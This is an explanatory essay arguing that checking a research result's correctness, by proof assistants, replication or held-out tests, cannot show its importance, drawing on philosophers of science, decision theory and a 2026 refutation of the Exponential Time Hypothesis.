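# Why verifying a research result cannot show that it matters

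## What does checking a result establish, and what does it leave open?

Verifying a research result means checking that it is correct, using a procedure that other people can repeat. A result is correct when its claim is true, or when the proof or evidence behind it supports the claim as stated. Significance, or importance, is how much the result matters to what people want to understand or do. It is separate from correctness, and every field produces some results that are correct but unimportant.

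Statisticians and philosophers of mathematics have long distinguished between whether a result is correct and whether it matters. The distinction now matters in practice to AI developers, who train systems to do research and rely on automatic checks to identify successful attempts. How much a check can establish depends on what it examines.

### How the common checks work

Mathematics has the strictest kind of checking. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has far too many steps for a person to check, so mathematicians use a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, the most popular proof assistant, a user enters a statement and then its proof,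 often citing theorems from mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same test to a proof from a language model that guessed a thousand times as to one from a professor, so a reader who trusts the kernel need not trust either. Although no other field has a check this firm, the kernel can have faults of its own. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that can let an invalid proof through.

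Checks on experimental findings are less conclusive. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility, which means getting consistent results from the original data and code, from replicability, which means getting consistent results in a new study with its own data. Nosek and Errington's *What is replication?* (2020) adds that a study counts as a replication only if a matching outcome would raise confidence in the original claim and a contrary outcome would lower it; otherwise, the study does not test the claim.

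Even a well-run replication rarely gives a clear yes or no. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the original direction, but the figure ranged from about 29% to 75% across thirteen criteria. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examines how those criteria behave and concludes that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle the matter.

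A failed replication can also mislead. Nosek and Errington describe how Otto Loewi used frog hearts to show that nerves signal with chemicals. Later attempts to repeat the experiment, including Loewi's own, failed until researchers realised that the season mattered. The first experiment had used winter frogs, and the effect is much harder to demonstrate in summer frogs.

In machine learning, developers usually check a system by setting some examples aside, training it on the rest, and counting how many of the held-out examples it gets right. This is meant to separate learning from memorising, but it fails when the held-out examples are too similar to the training ones. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, therefore recommend holding out whole families of problems and removing near-duplicates. A good score under these conditions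 supports the narrow claim that the system does well on problems of this sort. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of general research ability.

### Five questions about a result

"Is it right?" is only one of the things a reader might want to know. There are at least five:

1. Is the argument valid?
2. Does the formal statement say what its author meant?
3. Is the result new?
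4. Can people understand it?
5. Does it matter?

Research outside mathematics may have no formal statement, but a similar worry is that the experiment or test may not measure what the claim is about.

| Question | A proof assistant accepts the proof | A replication succeeds | The system scores well on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid? | Yes, given the axioms and a sound kernel | More likely, by degrees | Yes, for data like the test data |
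| Says what its author meant? | No answer | Some evidence, if the new team used different materials | No answer |
| New? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Understandable? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Important? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

A mismatch between a formal statement and its intended meaning is easy to overlook. Xena gives an example in two lines of Lean, which state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. The statement compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

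A mistake in formalizing a theorem does little harm if it makes the statement false, because nobody will get the kernel to accept a proof. Mistakes that make the statement trivially true are more worrying, because the kernel accepts those proofs as readily as any other. Jiang and colleagues describe an audit of five collections of Lean test problems that confirmed 398 defects by machine. Some were vacuous theorems, which are true only because nothing meets their conditions.

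The remedy is to read the statement carefully, which can take a lot of work. According to Xena, one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib just to state it.

Experimenters who repeat a study also have to decide what the original claim was about, which they cannot determine from the data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Depending on what the claim was about, a team repeating the study today should use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the country where the participants live.

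A kernel cannot show that a result is new, because it checks the proof against rules of logic and has no record of what mathematicians have already published. Jiang and colleagues discuss a test called PriorProof, which looks for a proof's techniques in a dated collection of formal proofs, but they point out that absence from one collection does not make an idea new. Establishing novelty takes a search of the literature and people who know the field, and even a novel result may be unimportant.

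A valid proof does not always provide understanding, as some well-known cases show. The four-colour theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through thousands of cases, and the proof was controversial. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) quote the mathematician William Thurston, who attributed the controversy to people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, since few doubted that it was.

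Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of formal checking, is more relaxed about this. He remarks in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that mathematics already contains papers with 20 authors, each of whom understands only one part. Either way, correctness and exposition need separate marks, as in First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics. In its third batch, the leading system had nine successes for correctness and four full scores for exposition.

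Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a correct proof has value to mathematicians only if the theorem is also interesting, by which they mean that mathematicians learn something from it that bears on their goals. They also argue that correctness is not strictly necessary. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 founded algebraic topology, but it had so many errors that five supplements did not entirely clear them up. One false claim in this work led to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century. Poincaré's mistakes were fruitful because other people found and repaired them, so they are hardly a reason to do without checks. Still, the two arguments show that a result can be correct but unimportant, or important despite its errors.

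### Endless true sums

A theorem can pass verification and still be trivial. For example, the sums 2 + 3 = 5, 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 5 = 9 all have the form n + (n + 1) = 2n + 1. A program of a few lines can write out one such statement for every n, with a one-word proof that tells Lean to calculate both sides and compare them. Lean's kernel will accept every one, so the program could produce an enormous number of verified theorems overnight.

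Each of these theorems is as certain as any other that Lean has accepted. Lean's kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it, and the result is the same for a proof of 2 + 3 = 5 as for a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The sums also do well on the other questions. Each is written exactly as its author meant it, and a child can understand it. They can even be new. If n is a randomly chosen 40-digit number, almost certainly nobody has written down that sum before. A result can therefore be valid, faithfully stated, understandable and, in a literal sense, novel without anyone having a reason to want it.

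Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a result's value is its value to the actual aims of mathematics, and that producing sentences a proof system permits is not one of those aims. This is their reply to a version of the objection that whether anybody wants a result is only a matter of current fashion. They consider it through an old joke that there can be no uninteresting numbers, because the least of them would be interesting for that reason. Thurston, whom they also quote, compared producing such sentences to what people new to computers do when they print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want the list.

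It is fair to object that no serious researcher would submit such sums, and the example doesn't show how often real research resembles them. But it does show that a proof assistant's certificate alone gives no information about a theorem's importance. If a certified theorem turns out to matter, that is because of which theorem was chosen.

### Importance and statistical significance

In statistics, "significant" has a technical meaning that is easily confused with importance. It rests on the p-value, which is roughly the probability, under a specified statistical model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, sets out the position that the American Statistical Association adopted in 2016, including the principle that a p-value does not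 measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. Even a tiny effect can yield a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

Suppose a researcher compares the average heights of two groups of m people each, and heights vary with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. The difference between the averages becomes statistically significant at roughly 1.96 × 7 × √(2/m) centimetres. With 50 people in each group, that is nearly 3 centimetres. With about 344,500 in each, it is a third of a millimetre. A difference of that size in the larger study is probably real, but it is too small to matter for fitting clothes.

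*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users and concludes that emotions spread from one user to another without direct interaction. The effects were small, and a critic on The Society Pages, a sociology site, complained that the paper did not acknowledge how much so large a sample raises the chance of a significant result. The paper had defended the importance of the finding by arguing that, across all of Facebook, a small effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional status updates a day. That argument is legitimate and may be right, but it depends on the size of Facebook and on what people should care about, and the p-value measures neither.

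### Automated researchers and verifiable rewards

An automated researcher is an AI system that chooses or receives research problems, works on them and reports results with little human help. Developers often build and steer such systems with verifiable rewards, which are training or selection signals that the system gets when its output passes an automatic check. In mathematics, for example, a language model might write many attempts at a proof. A proof assistant then checks each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. After training, developers can use the same signal as a filter by generating a thousand attempts and keeping those that pass.

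Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science that AI answers look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Formal verification is attractive because confident prose has no effect on the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks the proof. But the check has to be strict. Lean lets a user write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, and Jiang and colleagues report audits in which a weaker filter, which compiled the code and scanned its text, could miss a hidden "sorry". A fuller kernel-level check rejected some outputs that weaker filters had passed.

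A stricter check can establish more reliably whether an argument is valid, but not whether the result matters. A reward based only on such a check is the same for a correct 40-digit sum as for a proof of a theorem that mathematicians have wanted for a century. When systems that use these rewards work on important problems, it is usually because a person chose those problems.

Until recently, proving and checking results took so much work that few were certified. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years. But in 2026, Hales reports, Anthropic's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. AI also became "remarkably good at proving theorems" that year, according to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). Once developers could release correct new results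 by the hundred, somebody had to decide which deserved attention.

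## What makes one true result matter more than another?

Choosing among correct results requires a standard of importance. One possible source is the purpose of inquiry, which many philosophers have taken to be truth. In *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, Hu (2016) defines veritism, the strict form of this view, as the claim that only true beliefs have basic value from the standpoint of knowledge. On this view, following the evidence, for example, has value because it leads to true beliefs.

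Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have had trouble accepting that any truth is worth something and that researchers could gather whichever truths are easiest to find. Both would follow if truth were all that mattered.

### Why not count grains of sand?

Ernest Sosa raised this difficulty in his 2001 essay "For the Love of Truth?" with the example of someone at the beach counting the grains in a handful of sand. Nobody would have known the answer before, but it hardly seems worth having.

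Many epistemologists conclude that inquiry aims at significant truth, not just truth. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, collects several versions of the argument for this. William Alston wrote that if piling up truths were the only goal, people could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compared a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts, and the theory seems better to know.

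Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch hold that learning any truth is good, though people with limited time usually have better things to do. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, tests this view by imagining an immortal reader at a library desk with 53 motes of dust on it. Counting the motes still has no appeal, even as a purely intellectual exercise, but most people would be tempted to turn over a sheet of paper lying face down on the same desk. Grimm suggests that they want something besides another truth, perhaps to return the paper to its owner or to find out somebody's business. Grimm admits that a lack of appeal does not prove a lack of value, but it is the best evidence available.

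Sosa later separated two questions that the sand example combines, how to judge a belief and whether its subject is worth investigating. As Grimm (2008) explains in *Epistemic Normativity*, Sosa treats truth as the standard for judging beliefs, much as hitting the target is the standard for judging a shot. A critic can judge the shot without caring whether the target was worth hitting. A count of dust motes can therefore be careful or sloppy, whether or not it was worth making. Whether anyone should spend a life counting blades of grass is a question for what Sosa calls intellectual ethics.

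Grimm objects that this makes criticizing a belief too much like criticizing a move in a card game. A person who agrees that a belief is unjustified has a reason to reconsider it, whatever their goals. Grimm explains this by arguing that people depend on one another for information and cannot foresee which facts others will need, so they should look after the supply of information as they would a supply of clean water. That is a good reason to be accurate about trivial matters, but it gives little help in choosing between facts about sand and facts about stars, because nearly any fact might be useful to someone.

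### Can truths differ in size?

Treanor defends the view that inquiry aims only at truth. The argument against this view assumes that every true sentence contains the same amount of truth, and Treanor questions that assumption. "Affan has a daughter and a son" is better to know than "Affan has a daughter" because it contains more truth. A sentence about how stars form from collapsing clouds of hydrogen may likewise contain more truth than one about the distance between two grains of sand, which could explain why someone would prefer to know it. The sentence about sand might count as one truth, as three if "x is a grain", "y is a grain" and the distance count separately, or as five if the existence of each grain also counts. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs.

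Hu replies with a case in which two people's numbers of true beliefs differ so much that an exact count is unnecessary. One person knows how many commas appear on every page of every book published since 1990. Another knows only that combustion needs oxygen. Publishers brought out more than 2.2 million books between 1990 and 2013, so at a hundred pages each, the first person has over 220 million true beliefs about commas. The belief about oxygen may contain several smaller truths, but surely not that many, and it still seems more valuable to know.

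An answer could be built on a later paper by Treanor, *Perspectivalism about knowledge and error* (2019), which argues that the number of truths does not measure the amount of truth. Suppose Charlie knows that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, that it grew up around a castle and that about 500,000 people live there. Zachary knows just as many facts, such as that Genghis Khan never visited Edinburgh and that the city is not identical to the number 5. Charlie knows more about Edinburgh, because anything that fitted Charlie's description would have to be a lot like Edinburgh, while Zachary's description also fits the Andromeda Galaxy.

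This measure depends on similarity, which raises another problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things have equally many properties in common, so judging how alike they are means deciding which properties are important. He thought that which properties are important varied with every change of context and interest. Treanor hopes to find an account of importance that does not depend on anyone's interests, but concedes that the measure has to rely on some notion of importance.

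Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Stephen Grimm explicitly tie the value of a true belief to people's interests. On their view, a true belief is worth more the more people want its question answered. Hu objects that truth then cannot be the only source of value, because two equally true beliefs can differ in worth. Sass defends a version in which the value of significance still derives entirely from truth. This dispute makes little practical difference to anyone choosing among research results, since both sides need a ranking that truth alone does not supply.

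### Facts that recur and theorems that connect

Scientists have had to make such rankings to do their work. Henri Poincaré opened *Science and Method* (1908) with Leo Tolstoy's complaint that science for its own sake is absurd. Because the number of facts is practically infinite, scientists must choose which to study, and Tolstoy wanted them to choose by practical and moral need rather than curiosity. He thought they had better things to do than count the ladybirds on the planet.

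Poincaré agreed that scientists must choose which facts to study, but he thought they should prefer facts that are likely to recur, because those can be used many times. He imagined a world with billions of equally common chemical elements instead of the few dozen then known. Nearly every pebble would be made of something new, and nothing learned from one would help with the next. Science is possible because the actual world repeats itself. Once scientists have found a rule, however, they should look for cases where it is most likely to fail, since another confirming case adds little.

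By this standard, the number of grains in a handful of sand matters little because it applies to nothing else. The formula n + (n + 1) = 2n + 1 also matters more than any single sum that follows from it. Anyone who has the formula can work out every such sum, while a particular sum of 40-digit numbers will probably never come up again.

But researchers have to choose which facts to study before they know which will recur. Poincaré relied on researchers' sense of simplicity and beauty, which he thought tended to lead them to useful facts. That may be true, but it is a claim about how good trained scientists are at guessing, and his argument about pebbles does not establish it.

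G. H. Hardy, an English number theorist, gave a standard for pure mathematics in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He called a theorem "serious" when its ideas connect naturally and illuminatingly with a large body of other mathematical ideas. His examples were Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and the Greek proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. He contrasted these with the fact that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089), which he thought suited a puzzle column. This fact is a little surprising and easy to check, but it doesn't lead to further mathematics.

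Hardy looked for two qualities in a serious theorem. The first is generality: its ideas turn up in many mathematical constructions and in proofs of quite different theorems. He warned that too much generality can make a statement insipid. The second is depth. Hardy pictured mathematical ideas as lying in layers, with the lower layers usually harder to reach. A mathematician can state Euclid's theorem using whole numbers alone, but needs the deeper idea of an irrational number to understand what the Greeks discovered about the square root of 2.

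He admitted that depth was hard to define, even for mathematicians who could recognise it. His standard also requires a judge who knows the surrounding mathematics, which changes over time. Weatherall and Wolfson make the related point that even true theorems about structures with few links to the rest of mathematics may have no bearing on what mathematicians do. If somebody later found a link, the same theorem could become interesting without any change to its proof.

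### Polanyi's three parts of scientific merit

While Hardy wrote about one subject, Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, describes standards meant to cover every science from astronomy to medicine. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, divided the merit of a contribution into plausibility, scientific value and originality.

A contribution must first be plausible, given what scientists already believe. Polanyi's example is some simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. They seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire, which would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi consulted found no fault with the experiments, but they didn't believe the results or think the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they had missed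 nothing by dismissing them.

Polanyi judged the scientific value of a result by its accuracy, its importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of its subject. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Polanyi thought living things much more interesting than the inanimate objects of physics, but physics compensates with precise measurements and theories of wide scope. He judged originality separately, by how much a discovery should surprise scientists. The discovery of Neptune, in his view, showed great daring and ingenuity but had no great systematic importance.

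These standards conflict. Plausibility and scientific value encourage scientists to conform, while originality rewards dissent, and Polanyi considered this tension essential. He relied on the judgement of the scientific community to weigh the standards, and gave no formula for doing so. Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge work close to their own, and these overlapping areas of competence connect all the fields. Peer review is the most familiar institution for applying such judgements.

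If each group trusts the next, a mistake can spread along the whole chain. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work of great merit, but he thought the risk worth taking because journals without such discipline would fill with trash. The Rayleigh case supports him only in part. Physicists were right to ignore a surprising result in that case, but we can't tell from it how often they are wrong to ignore one.

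### Weinberg's grades for whole fields

Polanyi expected public money to follow scientific opinion. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wanted taxpayers' interests to count directly. In *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964; first published in 1963), he looks for a way to set priorities among fields that may have only government support in common.

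Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* summarises Weinberg's scheme. The internal criteria, which come from within a field, are whether it is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria concern the reasons for supporting the field, and Weinberg named three: technological, scientific and social merit. A field has scientific merit to the extent that it contributes to and illuminates neighbouring sciences, so even its scientific value depends partly on people outside it.

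Weinberg gave more weight to the external criteria and used them to judge scientific fields. *Criteria for scientific choice I II*, a set of notes on his 1963 essay and its sequel, reproduces his verdicts on five of them.

| Field | Readiness and people | Value to other sciences | Value to technology and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Highest grades for both | A+ | Very high for society, probably high for medicine |
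| High-energy physics | Plenty to do, and the best people | Poor | Essentially nil |
| Nuclear energy | Very timely, good people | Wide ramifications | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Good people, but no clear line of attack | Closely related to one another | Relevant to every part of human life |
| Crewed space exploration | Good people, readiness unclear | Remote | Remote |

He bluntly questioned prestige as an argument for crewed spaceflight, asking whether putting a man on the Moon would bring more of it than solving the waterlogging of farmland in Pakistan's Indus Valley.

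The best-known disagreement was over high-energy physics, the study of particles smaller than the atomic nucleus. Victor Weisskopf, who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, answered Weinberg in *Two Open Letters*, an exchange between them printed in June 1964. Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria, and even the definition of scientific merit, but reached the opposite verdict. He argued that research on the structure of protons and neutrons could hardly be remote from science, because these particles make up ordinary matter. Weinberg had praised the discovery that some particle processes violate parity, meaning that the laws of nature are not the same for left and right. Weisskopf pointed out that this discovery had little practical use in other disciplines and mattered because it changed physicists' idea of symmetry.

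Weinberg replied that few other scientists were waiting for results from high-energy physics in order to proceed. In 1926, by contrast, the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up work across the physical sciences, until quantum mechanics supplied one. Weisskopf thought a discovery illuminated other sciences if it changed how scientists understand the world, while Weinberg looked for a change in what they can do. Weisskopf also predicted a direct connection, suggesting that particle physics would help explain violent events at the centres of galaxies. Astronomers now attribute those events mainly to matter falling into giant black holes, so that connection has proved weaker than he expected.

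People who agreed on the criteria still reached different verdicts. Kuhn similarly observes in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that scientists choosing between theories may share standards such as accuracy and scope but interpret or weigh them differently, and that proof cannot settle the dispute.

### Kitcher on significance and human interests

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives a reason to expect such disputes. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that nature does not determine which questions are important. He compares scientific theories to maps. A railway map and a geological map of the same city can both be accurate, but they show different features because their users want different information, and no single map would be best for everyone.

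Kitcher represents the importance of research with "significance graphs", in which points stand for questions, claims, instruments and techniques, and arrows show how one item gets its significance from another. Suppose people wonder how a fertilised egg becomes an animal. A biologist might approach this by asking which genes are active in the early embryo of a fruit fly. Answering that requires a way to make the activity visible, so the chemistry of a certain dye becomes significant too. Few people outside the laboratory have wondered about the dye, but it is significant because it helps answer the question about the fly, which in turn helps answer the question about eggs and animals that many people ask.

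The graph shows how a result can look trivial to an outsider and still matter. It also shows how researchers can lose sight of why their work mattered, if they keep improving the dye after biologists have found a better method. A technique can therefore gain or lose significance as the questions around it change.

One objection is that people can have bad or ignorant interests, and that importance should not depend on popularity. Kitcher answers with an ideal he calls well-ordered science, in which representatives of the public would learn from experts what research might achieve, learn about each other's needs, and revise their preferences before setting the agenda. This is more demanding than a vote, and nobody could carry it out in full. It also leaves some hard cases open, such as a result that nobody wanted until someone had found it.

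### Fruitfulness and the problem of hindsight

A result may also matter because of what researchers do with it. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, made this idea central to his 1970 essay on research programmes. A programme is a series of theories that share a core while scientists change the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to fit facts that others have already found.

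Edmond Halley used Newton's physics to argue that comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one object on a long orbit, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. It did, sixteen years after his death. A description of the earlier orbits alone could have been equally correct, but the successful prediction gave astronomers a reason to apply the method to other comets.

Lakatos applied this standard to whole programmes, not to single papers. Even for programmes, it works much better in retrospect. A degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos allowed that a scientist might reasonably stay with one in the hope that it would. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend replied that the standard then gives no advice, because it sets no time limit. At most, it seems to advise scientists to keep an honest record of how a programme is doing.

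A mathematical result may be fruitful more because of its proof than because of its statement. Weatherall and Wolfson describe a thought experiment from the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought this would end mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. That is probably too gloomy, since people could still ask for explanations of the oracle's answers. But a bare list of truths would lack much of what makes a theorem fruitful. William Thurston's view that mathematics aims at human understanding also suggests this.

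### What a finding is worth to a decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a more exact measure of how much a result matters to someone who has to act. Ronald Howard defined it in "Information Value Theory" (1966). The value of a piece of information is the expected outcome of the best choice with it, minus the expected outcome of the best choice without it, where an expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

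Suppose a developer is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Deployment is worth +10 if the system is safe and −100 if it is not, and holding back is worth 0. The developer thinks the system has a 0.9 probability of being safe. The expected value of deploying it is therefore

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = 9 − 10 = −1.

Holding back is slightly better, so the developer does that and gets 0.

If a test could reveal with certainty whether the system is safe, then nine times in ten the developer would learn that it is safe, deploy it and gain 10. Otherwise the developer would hold back and get 0. The expected value before seeing the answer is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the test is worth 9 − 0 = 9.

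By contrast, an equally certain finding about the number of commas in the system's manual would be worth 0, because the developer would still hold back no matter what the number was.

A finding can concern safety and still have no value for this decision. Deploying is worthwhile only if the probability of safety is above 100/110, or about 0.909. A study that could move the developer's estimate from 0.9 to either 0.895 or 0.905 would not change the choice, however carefully the researchers did it, because both estimates are below that threshold. The value of the perfect test also depends on what the developer already believes. If the developer starts at 0.99, the decision is worth 8.9 without the test and 9.9 with it, so the test adds only 1.

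The same method works for real tests, which make mistakes. Suppose a test passes 95% of safe systems but also 10% of unsafe ones, and the developer deploys only after a pass. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 7.55, which is far more than the value of a perfect count of commas.

This precision requires a list of choices, a probability for each possibility and a value for each outcome. Any of these is rarely available in basic research. Findings also can't always be valued separately. Suppose a system is safe only if two hidden settings match, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. Learning either setting alone leaves the probability of safety at 0.5, so the developer still holds back and the finding is worth 0. Learning both shows whether the system is safe and is worth 5. A funder who valued the two studies one at a time would reject both.

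### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All these ways of ranking results treat importance as a relation between a result and something else. A fact recurs in other settings, a theorem connects with other theorems, or a finding helps someone reach an aim. Even the intrinsic interest in Polanyi's list depends on people, who find animals more exciting than stones. A result can therefore gain importance long after someone has verified it. Euclid's proof was already valid when number theory gained a major practical use in the 1970s, as cryptographers began to build codes from large primes.

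Writers disagree about whether usefulness should guide the choice of research. Hardy was proud that his mathematics had made no practical difference to the world, and he wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Polanyi recalls appearing on a BBC programme with Bertrand Russell in January 1945, when neither could think of a technical use for relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded that July. Polanyi took this as evidence that nobody could steer science towards public benefit, an aim he called "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

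Weinberg also acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *Criteria for scientific choice I II*, that the principle behind the laser came before its uses, but he believed that such surprises were exceptions. Neither man counted them, so we cannot tell from their examples how often research with no apparent use turns out to have one. As a compromise, Weinberg's second essay proposed that governments could fund basic science at a fixed percentage of what they spend on the applied fields it might help. Biology would then receive money in proportion to spending on agriculture and medicine, and nobody would have to predict the use of each experiment.

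How much a result matters also depends on whose aims count. Polanyi wanted scientists to judge scientific merit and win the public's respect for their judgement. Weinberg thought that a field's own members could not decide what it was worth to everyone else, and Kitcher wanted informed citizens to set the agenda. In the deployment example, suppose the developer would bear only 10 of the 100 lost if the system proved unsafe, with other people bearing the rest. Deploying it untested would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the developer, so the perfect test would add only 1. For everyone together, untested deployment has an expected value of −1 and deployment guided by the test is worth 9, so the test adds 10 if the developer would otherwise deploy untested.

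## Could importance be checked the way a proof is checked?

If a result's importance lies in how it relates to its context, examining the result alone will not show whether it is important.

1. A checker's verdict depends only on the statement and on the proof or data offered for it. The same input gets the same verdict today and in fifty years.
2. A result's importance also depends on what else people know, what they want to understand or do, and what later work does with the result.
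3. These surroundings can change while the statement and proof stay exactly as they were.
4. When that happens, the importance can change but the verdict cannot. The verdict therefore does not determine the importance.

The argument assumes a checker without bugs, since fixing a bug can change a verdict. It applies to programs that give scores as well as to kernels that answer yes or no. Suppose a program read a theorem and its proof and scored their importance out of 100. The score would be a function f(s, p) of the statement s and the proof p, while importance is a function g(s, p, c) that also depends on the surroundings c. If g differs between two surroundings for the same s and p, no f can match it in both. The program might do well for a while, but its scores would stay the same after the surroundings changed.

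The second step follows from most accounts of importance, including Kitcher's, which traces significance to the questions people ask. The third step requires an actual case, and an unusually clear one appeared in computer science in October 2026.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, uses a set of switches and a list of rules to explain a puzzle that computer scientists call 3-SAT. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

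Researchers found algorithms much faster than trying every setting, but the number of steps still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm could avoid this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, states that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches. If c were 0.1, each extra switch would multiply this minimum by about 1.07.

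Nobody had proved ETH, but researchers assumed it in theorems about other problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists several of these theorems in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One is about cliques, which are groups of people in a social network who are all friends with each other. If ETH holds, finding large cliques also takes exponential time.

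The proof turns the switch puzzle into a problem about friends. Each rule becomes three people, one for each way to satisfy it. Two people are friends if they come from different rules and do not need the same switch in opposite positions. If there are r rules, a clique of r people must include exactly one person from each rule, so it describes a setting of the switches that satisfies them all. A fast way to find cliques would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. With four rules per switch, n switches become 12n people. If each switch multiplies the work by at least 1.07, each person must multiply it by at least 1.0058, or about 10²⁵ steps for 10,000 people.

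Computer scientists relied on theorems like this because they could rarely prove outright that a problem is hard. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow admitted that researchers could not be completely confident in the assumptions behind such theorems, including SETH, a stronger version of ETH. He thought the assumptions still indicated that a problem was extremely hard, because computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. The clique theorem therefore gave readers a good reason to stop looking for a much faster method.

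On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. The algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. That exponent grows more slowly than n, so 3-SAT does not require 2^(cn) steps for any constant c above 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both refutations came with Lean proofs.

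The clique theorem is still a theorem. The translation from switches to friends works as before, and Lean would accept a formal version of the proof just as it would have on 25 October. The theorem has become easier to prove, because any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false. For the same reason, mathematicians can now prove "if ETH holds, large cliques are easy to find". Neither theorem gives a reason to think cliques are hard or easy to find.

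Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH does not make all its consequences false. Some of the problems may still be as hard as researchers thought, but the theorems no longer support that belief. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), a paper on finding short networks that connect a set of points, notes that many questions researchers had settled under ETH "become open again". Fortnow called a new textbook on hardness results, by his fellow blogger Bill Gasarch and two colleagues, "badly timed".

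### Which theorems lost their point?

All of these theorems remained verified, but some lost more of their importance than others. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many of the old results survive in a slightly weaker form if ETH is replaced with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH rules out algorithms whose exponent is n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1, but it allows exponents only slightly smaller than n. The new algorithms are consistent with SH.

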